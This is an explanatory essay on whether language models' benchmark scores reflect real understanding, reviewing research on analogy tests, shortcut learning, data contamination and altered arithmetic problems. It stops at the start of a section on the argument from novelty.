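# Whether benchmark scores overstate machine understanding: the evidence from analogy tests

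## What an analogy test asks of a machine

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, match or beat the average person on many tests of language and reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether these scores show understanding, meaning a grasp of a problem's concepts and relations that carries over to new cases. Analogy problems have become one of the main ways to test this. In an analogy, the same relations hold among different things, so a tester can change the things, keep the relations, and see whether the solver still finds the answer.

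The evidence so far is mixed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) changed the alphabet in simple letter puzzles and moved the blank in number grids. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT models fell sharply while people's held up, which shows that the models depended on the form of the original problems. Later models have closed some gaps. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 at matching stories by their causes. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), they argued from altered problems that the models' ability to reason by analogy is real. Neither the drop in accuracy nor the evidence of ability is enough alone to settle what the models understand, because right and wrong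 answers can each have several causes.

### Prediction, benchmarks and shortcuts

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers split a huge body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the ones before it. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its training text ran to more than 400 billion tokens. Developers then usually train the model further to respond well to people's requests. Nothing in the prediction stage singles out analogies, and Webb and colleagues called their results extremely surprising.

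A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. MMLU, one of the best known, has some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics. The score counts right answers but doesn't show how the system reached them. Ananya's Science News article *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* gives an example from a test of common sense. A tree crashes through the roof of a house in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The system must say whether "it" means the tree or the roof. People can answer "roof" because they know that roofs get repaired, but a model could give the same answer because "roof" and "repaired" appear together far more often in its training text than "tree" and "repaired" do.

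That pattern is a distributional regularity, and here it is also a shortcut, a feature that lets a model predict the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Yanai Elazar and colleagues checked for such shortcuts by giving the model RoBERTa nonsensical versions of the sentences, which people could not be expected to solve. Guessing would have scored at most 50 percent, but RoBERTa scored at least 60, so the wording contained clues to the answers.

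Performance is what a system scores on a test, and competence is the general ability that the test is meant to reveal. A shortcut raises performance above competence. Performance can also fall below competence when a task requires another skill that the solver lacks (an auxiliary demand). Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 a story about a genie who moves jewels between two bottles, then asked it how to move gumballs into a bowl that was out of reach. GPT-3 named all the main correspondences when asked to spell out the analogy, but its plans for the gumballs were mostly mechanical nonsense. Webb and colleagues plausibly blame weak physical reasoning rather than a failure to see the analogy. An observer who looked only at the final plans would have scored the analogy as missed.

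### Gentner's structure-mapping theory

A tester who changes a problem "while keeping the relation" needs some account of what the relation is. Much of the field takes its account from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. Gentner (1983) began *Structure-Mapping* by observing that a good analogy doesn't depend on most of what two things have in common. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. That both tend to be cylindrical doesn't strengthen the comparison. Similarly, 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, so counting shared features cannot explain what makes an analogy good.

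Gentner's explanation sorts a person's knowledge by its form. An attribute describes one object, as in LARGE(x). A relation connects two or more objects, as in COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation connects whole statements: CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] means that x's collision with y made y strike z. An analogy carries knowledge from a familiar subject, the base, to a less familiar one, the target. For Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system, the process runs like this:

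1. Pair the objects. The sun goes with the nucleus, and a planet goes with an electron.
2. Discard the attributes. The sun is yellow, but no one concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
3. Carry the relations across, with the new objects in place of the old. ATTRACTS(sun, planet) becomes ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron), and REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) becomes REVOLVES AROUND(electron, nucleus).
4. Where there are too many relations to carry, prefer the ones that belong to a connected system. MORE MASSIVE THAN(sun, planet) crosses over. HOTTER THAN(sun, planet) has exactly the same form and stays behind.

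Gentner's name for the preference in step 4 is the systematicity principle. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit constrain one another in the solar system, and an equation shows how:

F = G × m(sun) × m(planet) / R² = m(planet) × a(planet) = m(sun) × a(sun)

Here F is the gravitational force, G a constant, R the distance, m a mass and a an acceleration. Weaken the attraction and the distance grows; make the planet the heavier body and the sun would circle the planet. Temperature appears nowhere in the equation. The atom has a matching system, with electric charges where gravity has masses:

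F = k × q(nucleus) × q(electron) / R² = m(electron) × a(electron) = m(nucleus) × a(nucleus)

A listener does not need the equations. A vague sense that force, mass and motion hang together is enough to favour the right relations.

The theory had some experimental support from the start. Gentner had people write out what they took comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" to mean. They wrote mostly about relations, and they gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most relational information. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) restates the theory as four principles. Each element is matched with at most one other. If two relations correspond, the things they relate must correspond too. Connected systems of relations are preferred to isolated relations. Finally, the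 mapping must support new inferences. For example, someone who compares electrons in a circuit to passengers in subway tunnels can work out how a resistor will affect the current from how a narrow barrier affects the passengers.

The most important feature of Gentner's rules for machine testing is that they depend only on the form of the knowledge, not its content. Nucleus and electron, or two invented objects, can replace sun and planet, and the analogy still holds as long as the relations stay the same. A problem's relational structure is the set of relations among its parts. Its surface form is the words, symbols, order and layout in which it appears. Gentner called comparisons that share attributes but no relations, such as "a sunflower looks like the sun", mere appearance matches. A test designer wants to know whether a solver's answers rest on such matches.

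### Five kinds of problem

Word analogies are the oldest format. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) uses the example "horse is to donkey as wolf is to ____". People choose "fox" because a fox is to a wolf roughly what a donkey is to a horse. A solver relying on surface association could wrongly choose a word that often appears with "wolf", such as "pack" or "sheep".

In one letter-string analogy, abcd becomes abce, and the solver has to change ijkl in the same way. Most people answer ijkm because they see that the last letter was replaced by the next one in the alphabet. A solver that matches surface features copies the "e" and answers ijke.

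A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid of numbers with one cell missing. Webb and colleagues modelled theirs on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a picture test of reasoning, and used digits because GPT-3 could not process images. A simple one looks like this:

```
2  3  4
3  4  5
4  5  _
```

The answer is 6, since the numbers rise by one along every row and column. A solver that relies on which digits appear might pick 4, the most common, or 5, the nearest to the blank. Because the blank comes last, a text predictor could ignore the first two rows and still reach 6 by counting on from "4 5". Putting the blank in the middle of the grid prevents this.

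Story analogies test relations between events. In one that Lewis and Mitchell reprint, Julius the mule sees pears that look rotten and wants some to check, but he cannot reach them and is disappointed. The solver must choose which of two stories about a girl named Cindy matches it better. In the first, Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but she cannot afford them. In the second, she wants the records, cannot afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. Both stories include a desired object, an obstacle, a disappointment and a low opinion of the object, so counting shared events hardly distinguishes them. The first is the better match because the low opinion comes before the attempt and is a reason for it, as in the mule's story. The second has the plot of Aesop's fable about the fox and the sour grapes, so a solver that associates out-of-reach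 fruit with that fable may well choose it.

A grid puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver must find the rule that turns each "before" into its "after" and apply it to a new grid. Suppose every "before" has grey bars of different heights, and in every "after" the tallest bar is red. The designer intended the rule "paint the tallest bar red", which uses the concept of height. If the tallest bar is also the leftmost in every example, "paint the leftmost bar red" fits the examples equally well. This unintended rule gives a wrong answer only when the tallest bar in the new grid is not the leftmost.

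### Changing the surface and keeping the relation

A variant problem keeps the relational structure of the original but changes its surface form. For example, the letter-string problem can be set in an invented alphabet where e and m have traded places. Applying "successor" in this alphabet changes abcd to abcm, because m follows d, and should change ijkl to ijke, because e follows l. A solver that uses the ordinary alphabet, or copies the m from abcm, would answer ijkm instead. The method depends on Lewis and Mitchell's prediction that a solver that reasons about the relations should do about as well on the variants as on the originals, while one that relies on shortcuts or on similarity to its training data should do much worse.

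The prediction holds only if the change does not affect the difficulty. Lewis and Mitchell therefore gave both versions to people. They also asked the models which letter comes before or after a given letter in each invented alphabet, and the models mostly passed. A model that fails this check may have had trouble with the new alphabet rather than with the analogy.

A fall in accuracy is still weaker evidence against analogical ability than it looks, because people also rely on surface similarity. Gentner reviewed decades of experiments and reports that people find an analogy easier when the corresponding objects are similar, and harder when objects that do not correspond are similar. Surface similarity affects memory even more. In one study, people had to build a persuasive analogy for a scenario that paralleled a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario resembled the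 film on the surface, 70 percent used the film, compared with 30 percent when it did not. Most tests of language models present both halves of the analogy, so they don't require this kind of recall. Even so, some sensitivity to surface similarity is compatible with analogical ability, and the more informative measure is how much further the machine's accuracy falls than people's.

### Small worlds and best answers

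The letter strings come from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who devised them for Copycat, a computer program meant to make analogies as people do. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter, 1984) describes his years of searching for ever smaller domains that still showed the essentials of a good analogy. He compared the result to the ideal gas of physics, which never occurs in nature but isolates the properties that matter. Mitchell, who built Copycat with him, lists the little the program had to know in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001): the order of the alphabet in both directions, left and right, how to group letters, and how to count to about three. It used no words and ignored the shapes and sounds of letters, so a failure could not be blamed on missing facts about the world. Yet the domain's few concepts are general. A run such as AAA is a case of constancy,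 and ABC is a case of uniform change, which Hofstadter likened to steady motion in vision and a scale in music.

Hofstadter wanted a "pure, uncontaminated" domain, which was possible because Copycat contained only the knowledge its makers put in. A language model's training data includes the alphabet in its usual order many times and may include published letter-string problems as well. Contamination, in the current sense, is the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. Researchers use invented alphabets to try to restore the isolation Copycat had. Webb and colleagues wrote their digit matrices from scratch for the same reason, and say that the matrices cannot have been in GPT-3's training data. That is true of the set as a whole, but the types of rule it uses, such as a steady increase along a row, were much older.

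Even in this small world, people can disagree about the best answer. If ABC changes to ABD, what should PQRS change to? Hofstadter lists the replies roughly from best to worst. PQRT ("change the rightmost letter to its successor") is the clear favourite. PQRD ("change the rightmost letter to D") and PQDS ("change the third letter to D") follow, and near the bottom is ABD, which replaces the whole string. All of these rules fit the example. Hofstadter held that no fixed rule, however elaborate, picks the best answer in every case, and the target XYZ shows why. Z has no successor, so the favourite rule can't be applied. Most people answer XYA, treating the alphabet as a circle, while others say XYD or XYY. Many find WYZ the most satisfying once they see it. ABC is at the start of the alphabet and XYZ is at the end, so the solver reverses the rule and changes the leftmost letter to its predecessor.

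Mitchell admits that she may not be able to argue anyone out of a sincere preference for the literal answer. She explains, half-seriously, that few people have this preference because those who did would have been eaten by tigers in the Pleistocene. She suggests that human analogy-making evolved where it mattered for survival, and that people bring the same sense of the right level of abstraction to letters. Language models have no such evolutionary history and learn from the writing of people who do. Webb and colleagues nonetheless used their own human intuition to decide which answers were correct, and Lewis and Mitchell kept that definition to make the results comparable. A model that answers PQRD loses the point even though its rule fits the example, so accuracy on these problems partly measures agreement with people about which rule is the natural one.

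## The view that scores come from regularities in the data

A model that gives the answer people prefer may have found the relation in the problem, or it may have learned a pattern in text that leads to the same answer. Some researchers think such patterns explain most of the high scores. They cite experiments in which small changes to a test sharply lower a model's scores. Some also argue, without relying on test scores, that text alone leaves out what a model would need to understand it.

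### Form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to convey by using e. Understanding is recovering i from e. Training text contains only expressions, so adding more of it still provides no examples of the relation.

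They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A may accept this reply, but only because A supplies its meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

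Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots do much better, which weakens the story as a prediction, though a critic can reply that people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller expect memorisation to fail in the long run, because people keep forming new intentions about a changing world and no stock of memorised replies could cover them all, but they say it might still earn high scores on tests that don't require perfection.

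The main reply denies that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and a thing in the world. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that "justice" has no visible referent and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, yet people understand both. Even "postage stamp" isn't tied to any physical feature. People would still recognise a stamp that was made of glass or existed only online as something one pays for to have a letter delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts, and text carries a lot of information about those relations. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that a model trained only on text can recover much of the geometry of colour space, or which colours are close to which. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", just as people who didn't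 know that water is H₂O lacked part of the meaning of "water".

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply differently in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They keep the idea of reference and argue that a model might inherit it, because the words in its training text have a history of use by people who were in contact with the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that most people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy in much the same way. It also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

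A recent paper puts part of Bender and Koller's claim into mathematics. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, let M be the meaning a speaker intends, U the utterance, and C the context, which covers everything else, including the situation and the earlier conversation. H measures uncertainty in bits, and I measures how much uncertainty a piece of information removes:

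H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has only the utterance. It equals the uncertainty that remains when the context is known, plus the uncertainty that only context can remove. Suppose a builder shouts "Slab!" and, out of context, this is equally likely to mean "bring me a slab" or "look out for that slab". The left side is then one bit. On the building site everyone can see which he means, so the first term on the right is zero and the second is one bit. No system that has only the word can be right more than half the time, however much text it trained on. But the same limit applies to a person who finds the word on a slip of paper. A chatbot also reads the earlier conversation, which is part of C.

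Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from more than form, such as text with labels stating that one sentence follows from another. Cheng and Cotterell note that developers now train leading models on people's ratings of their answers, which carry some information about whether communication succeeded. The strict form of the argument therefore no longer covers most of the models that people use. The argument is also a poor guide to analogy tests. The relations in a letter-string problem hold among symbols on the page, so a system could find them without linking words to things in the world, though experiments are needed to show whether it does.

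### How a shortcut is learned

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 sentence pairs, a system has to say whether the second sentence follows from the first. It does in 500 of the pairs. When the people who wrote the sentences needed one that didn't follow, they often just added "not".

| | Second sentence contains "not" | Second sentence lacks "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Does not follow | 400 | 100 |
| Follows | 50 | 450 |

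The system starts with no preference, and training adjusts its parameters after each example. Of the 450 examples with "not", 400 strengthen the link between "not" and the answer "does not follow", and 50 weaken it. The link settles where the system gives that answer a probability of 400/450, or 89 percent. The rule "if there is a 'not', it doesn't follow; otherwise it does" is right for 400 pairs with "not" and 450 without, or 850 in total. A system can therefore score 85 percent without using the first sentence, and only the other 150 pairs push it towards anything better.

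Testing on new pairs by the same writers won't expose the shortcut, because the writers have the same habit and the rule will again score about 85 percent. The tester can expose it by using "not" equally often in both kinds of pair, which lowers the rule's score to 50 percent, or chance. The tester can also reverse the pattern, so that 50 of the pairs that don't follow contain "not" and 400 of the pairs that do follow contain it. The rule then scores 15 percent. A score far below chance is more informative than a score at chance, since a system that was only guessing would be right about half the time.

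### Shortcuts in tests of language understanding

Researchers found all of these patterns in real benchmarks between 2018 and 2020. In natural language inference, a task much like the invented one, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses. It got about 67 percent right on the SNLI dataset and 53 percent on MultiNLI, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. Paid workers had written the hypotheses to fit assigned labels, and they often wrote contradictions using words like "nobody" and "never".

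In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao studied a task in which the system picks the assumption that makes a reason support a claim. BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored 77 percent, three points below untrained people. They noticed that "not" and a few other words were more common in the correct assumptions. So they added a second version of each problem, with the claim negated and the right and wrong assumptions swapped, which made every cue word equally common in right and wrong assumptions. With these problems added, BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

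In MultiNLI, a hypothesis made up of words from the premise usually follows from it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set that includes many pairs for which this is false. For example, "the doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "the doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. BERT did well on MultiNLI, but Bender and Koller report that it scored significantly below chance on items designed so that relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer. This is hard to explain unless BERT was using word overlap.

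In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen later trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, varying only the random elements of training. The copies had nearly identical scores on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on HANS sentences that swap subject and object ranged from 0 to 66 percent, so they had learned quite different rules. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Tu and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, did better on HANS. They traced the gain to the few training examples that went against the shortcut, from which a model with more pretraining can learn more. In the invented dataset, the equivalent examples are the 150 pairs that the rule gets wrong.

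Larger models still had trouble with changes of wording. Erik Arakelyan and colleagues, whose work Ananya describes, took inference problems that six language models had answered correctly and paraphrased the hypotheses without changing their meaning. On datasets absent from training, the models changed as many as 58 percent of their decisions. The design exaggerates the problem somewhat because it excluded wrong guesses, which might have become correct after paraphrasing and offset the lucky guesses that became errors.

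Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that relying on regularities in the training data is a general feature of how neural networks learn. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in two corners of the image and the moons in the other two. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Nothing in its training favoured shape, and it would have scored full marks on a test set built the same way. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data.

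Writing test items carefully doesn't entirely remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, generated logic puzzles by computer, so human writing habits couldn't affect them. BERT was almost perfect on puzzles generated in the same way as its training set, but much worse on puzzles generated from the same space by a different procedure. It had learned statistical features of the puzzles, such as the number of rules, which is a clue to the answer because more rules give more ways to prove something.

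### Contamination and altered arithmetic problems

Critics also worry that large models have been trained on the test items, a problem called contamination. According to Ananya, OpenAI acknowledged in a technical report that GPT-4's training data included parts of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP. Ananya also mentions some evidence that GPT-3.5 had been exposed to MMLU. Outside researchers cannot check the training data of most models, but they can alter the test items and see whether the score falls.

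The best-known attempt is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions, and they concluded that the models do not truly reason. In a harder version, they added an irrelevant remark to the problems. For example, a problem about someone picking kiwis on three days mentions that five of the kiwis are smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Accuracy on this harder version fell by up to 65 percent.

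The name-and-number result has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models. They argue that 50 versions of one problem don't amount to 50 independent tests, since a hard problem tends to stay hard when the names change. When they allowed for differences in difficulty between problems, the scores of only 8 of the 20 models changed significantly. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained half of these eight cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried.

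These findings do not rule out a small effect, because with only 100 underlying problems, a real drop could easily miss significance. Many models' scores fell, but they all answered the same problems, so one shared cause, such as bigger numbers, could have lowered them all. Długosz and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models and the irrelevant remarks.

In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems and changed more than names. They rewrote each problem's story but kept its numbers and answer. For instance, they turned a spreading plague into a spreading rumour. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original GSM8K.

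| Model | Paraphrased | New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | New names, numbers and story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 0.1 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| o3 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.1 | 3.4 | 9.7 |

Paraphrasing barely affected the stronger models' scores, and new names and numbers lowered them by one or two points. The drops in the last column look larger, and the size of the numbers can't explain this, since the rewriting didn't change them. The selection of problems explains at least some of it. Singh and colleagues gave each rewritten problem to three other models and applied an extra filter to those on which all three agreed, so the final set leans towards problems that a model had already got wrong. Under the strictest filter, which removed every problem on which the three agreed, the average relative drop rose to about 28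 percent. Reviewers confirmed that the problems made sense, but this doesn't show that people would find the new stories as easy as the old ones.

Irrelevant remarks also disrupt models much less than they used to. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added distractions to the same 100 source problems in graded steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was the only model tested whose performance collapsed.

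Logic problems provide a little evidence as well. *INDUCTION* (2026) gives models small sets of objects and asks for a formula that captures a concept. A pilot study renamed every symbol in 30 problems, so that P became "Foo" and R became "Blorp". GPT-5.2 went from 20 correct to 22, and Gemini 3 from 12 to 10. Thirty problems are too few to detect a modest effect, but a model that depended heavily on the usual symbols would have done far worse.

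### Accuracy that follows the probability of the answer

The most distinctive evidence for this view comes from a prediction by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023). In *Embers of Autoregression*, they reasoned that a system built to predict text should keep some of a text predictor's tendencies whatever task it is given. It should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on a task with one right answer, where likelihood is irrelevant. They compare this to back pain in humans, whose ancestors' bodies evolved for walking on four legs.

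"Embers of Autoregression" (McCoy et al., 2023) reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Two of the tasks were decoding a cipher in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and reversing the order of a list of words. Each takes the same steps whether or not the answer is a likely sentence, but GPT-4 did better when it was. It decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and 13 percent when they were unlikely strings of words. On the reversal task, it scored 97 percent when the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent when it wasn't.

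The frequency of the task also mattered. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 is a common formula in text because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and GPT-4 applied it correctly to 328. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 is no harder, but GPT-4 answered 457.6 for the same number, when the correct result is 490.2. Its wrong answers could also be fluent. Given a coded sentence that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 produced a grammatical sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

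McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which the models make mistakes, because differences in accuracy can't appear when every answer is right. Their figures therefore show how the models fail but are of little use for estimating how often they fail in ordinary use. Their follow-up, *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (2024), tested o1, an early reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but was still more accurate when the correct answer was a more probable piece of text.

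Newer models make fewer mistakes on simple tasks, so the effect is harder to detect there. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on counting letters. They were right 80.3 percent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 percent with high reasoning, and two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. Because the study did not compare likely answers with unlikely ones, it can't show whether the bias is gone or the task is now too easy to reveal it.

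### From failed variants to general ability

Critics argue from these results that a benchmark score supports a claim about general ability only if the test items represent the wider range of tasks that the ability should cover. Published items enter the training data, and developers tune their systems towards the tests that bring attention, so the items stop being representative. Similarly, coaching people for an IQ test raises their scores but makes those scores less predictive. Also, a task that requires intelligence in people may not require it in a machine, as chess programs showed. Elazar tells Ananya that a good result on a dataset shows only that the model does well on that dataset.

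The argument so far shows convincingly that a high score is insufficient evidence of general ability. Many critics go further and say that failure on altered problems shows that the ability is absent. In Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, Mitchell gives a version of the standard behind this claim, saying that the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation".

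This step is the weakest, because reliability comes in degrees and failure on some variants shows only that an ability has limits. In the cipher tests, a system that could only recall familiar sentences would almost never decode an unlikely string of words, because there are too many possible strings to guess the right one by luck. GPT-4 did so 13 percent of the time, and it correctly reversed unlikely word lists more than half the time. These results suggest that it could partly carry out the procedure but that a bias towards likely text often caused errors. That weakness is a reason for users to worry, but it is different from having no procedure at all.

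The pattern of a model's failures is more informative than the fact that it fails. If accuracy falls when a tester changes a name that has nothing to do with the answer, the model was probably relying on the name. If accuracy falls when the numbers get longer, the model may know the method but slip in carrying it out, as people do. These two causes can be hard to tell apart, as with multiplication. Nouha Dziri and colleagues, in work that Ananya reports, found that GPT-4 and its predecessors got hardly any four- and five-digit multiplications right. When they checked the intermediate steps, they found that some correct final answers followed from wrong steps. Slips could explain the wrong answers but not these correct ones, which were therefore better evidence for the critics.

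Comparing models with people on the same items strengthens the critics' case. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught people and language models an invented verb, "blorked", using only active sentences, then tested them on passive ones, such as "the … has always been blorked by the …". In one experiment, only white things could blork and only red things could be blorked, a pattern that fits no English verb. People applied the pattern to the passive with no reliable loss of accuracy, while every model did worse on the passive. The models succeeded only when the nouns suited a familiar verb, such as "drink", with people as subjects and beverages as objects. The models' knowledge of grammar seems tied to particular words and meanings in a way that people's is not. However, the largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters,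 far fewer than GPT-3.

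## The view that abstract reasoning emerges from prediction

Researchers who hold this view accept that language models learn from statistical patterns in text, but deny that the patterns have to be shallow. Suppose a model must continue the list "hot, cold; tall, short; early, …". It could learn thousands of separate pairs, such as "late" often following "early". It could also learn something that works like the concept "opposite", which would help with every such list, including pairs absent from its training data. Training strengthens whatever improves prediction, so it may well favour the concept.

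Webb and colleagues apply this reasoning to analogy. People's writing is full of analogies, so predicting it accurately probably requires some ability to appreciate them. The ability would then be emergent, a by-product of prediction that nobody trained for directly. They call it "parasitic on natural human intelligence", because they see no reason a model trained without human text would develop it.

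### Four tests of GPT-3

In 2023, Webb and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem and compared its performance with people's. The tests were zero-shot, meaning GPT-3 was not trained on the tasks or given solved examples.

| Task | People | GPT-3 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | 40 students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Better on average on every type of problem |
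| Letter strings | 57 UCLA students | Better overall, mainly on the simplest problems |
| Word analogies | Online workers, two groups of students, and an estimate for SAT takers | As good or better on three sets, slightly worse on one |
| Story analogies | 54 UCLA students | Clearly worse |

The digit matrices use several kinds of rule. A constant rule repeats a digit along a row or column, and a progression raises or lowers it by one or two at each step. Another rule puts the same three digits in every row in a different order. In some logic problems, the middle cell of each row contains every digit from the cells on either side. Harder problems apply a separate rule to each position within the cells:

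```
7 1    8 9    6 3
6 9    7 3    5 1
5 3    6 1    _ _
```

The left-hand digits fall by one down each column, so the missing one is 4. The right-hand digits in every row are 1, 9 and 3, so the missing one is 9. The grid contains no 4, so a solver can't reach this answer by copying.

When GPT-3 wrote its own answers to the matrices, its odds of being right were 1.88 times the students'. If the students had got 60 percent right, for example, GPT-3 would have got about 74 percent. The best student solved every problem, so this result doesn't put GPT-3 beyond human ability. The students took part for course credit, so their average may reflect effort as well as skill.

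GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same problems, including progressions, problems that mixed several rules, and logic problems that scrambled the matching digits. In another experiment, GPT-3 and 47 other students got the problems in order of difficulty. Both did worse on progressions than when the order was random, probably because they mistook the progressions for the three-digit rule they had just been using.

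Webb and colleagues take these similarities as signs of a human-like process, but the evidence is modest. Across the 32 varieties of matrix, the correlation between GPT-3's accuracy and the students' was 0.39, so one accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in the other. Problems with more rules also give any solver more chances to make mistakes, whatever its method. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, use this study as their main example and argue that a match between one model and people is at most a proof of possibility. To learn what produces the match, researchers need to compare models that differ in design or training. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, took a step toward this by repeating the matrix test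 with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose parameters are public. They found the same main effects, so the effects don't depend on one company's model.

The letter-string problems combined six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with its successor, with up to three complications, such as reversing the target or putting an x after every letter. Both GPT-3 and the students became less accurate as complications were added, and the correlation between their accuracy across problem types was higher here, at 0.7. GPT-3 did worse when the problem was written as an ordinary sentence or lacked the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern", but its accuracy stayed within the students' range.

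For the word analogies, Webb and colleagues counted the option to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability as its answer, instead of asking it to write one. This is a natural way to test a text predictor, but the model could choose correctly through word association. In "love is to hate as rich is to …", with "poor" and "wealthy" as the options, the correct answer is "poor", which also often appears with "rich".

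GPT-3 did worst on the stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses, the hawk gives him feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. The two possible matches have the same main events, but only one keeps their causes. When the matches were about similar characters, such as an eagle and a sportsman, GPT-3 chose the right one more often than chance. When they were about different subjects, warring countries and computers, its preference for the right one was not statistically significant. The students did well on both kinds, and 15 of the 54 made no mistakes. GPT-4 was almost perfect with the similar characters and above chance with the warring countries.

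Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a few problems that an analogy helps to solve. In one, a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. Without a story to draw on, GPT-3 suggested placing a radioactive source in or near the tumour. With a story in its input about a general who splits his army into small groups and sends them to a fortress by different roads, it suggested aiming several weak rays from different directions. When the researchers added two unrelated stories, GPT-3 gave its first answer again until a prompt told it to consider the earlier stories. People show the same pattern. GPT-3 also went back to its first answer once the general's story was no longer in its input, so the analogy had no lasting effect.

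### The argument from novelty

GPT-3 solved many problems whose answers it had never stored. A system that could only repeat stored answers would have failed on them, so the main inference from these results is that GPT-3 was doing more than that.

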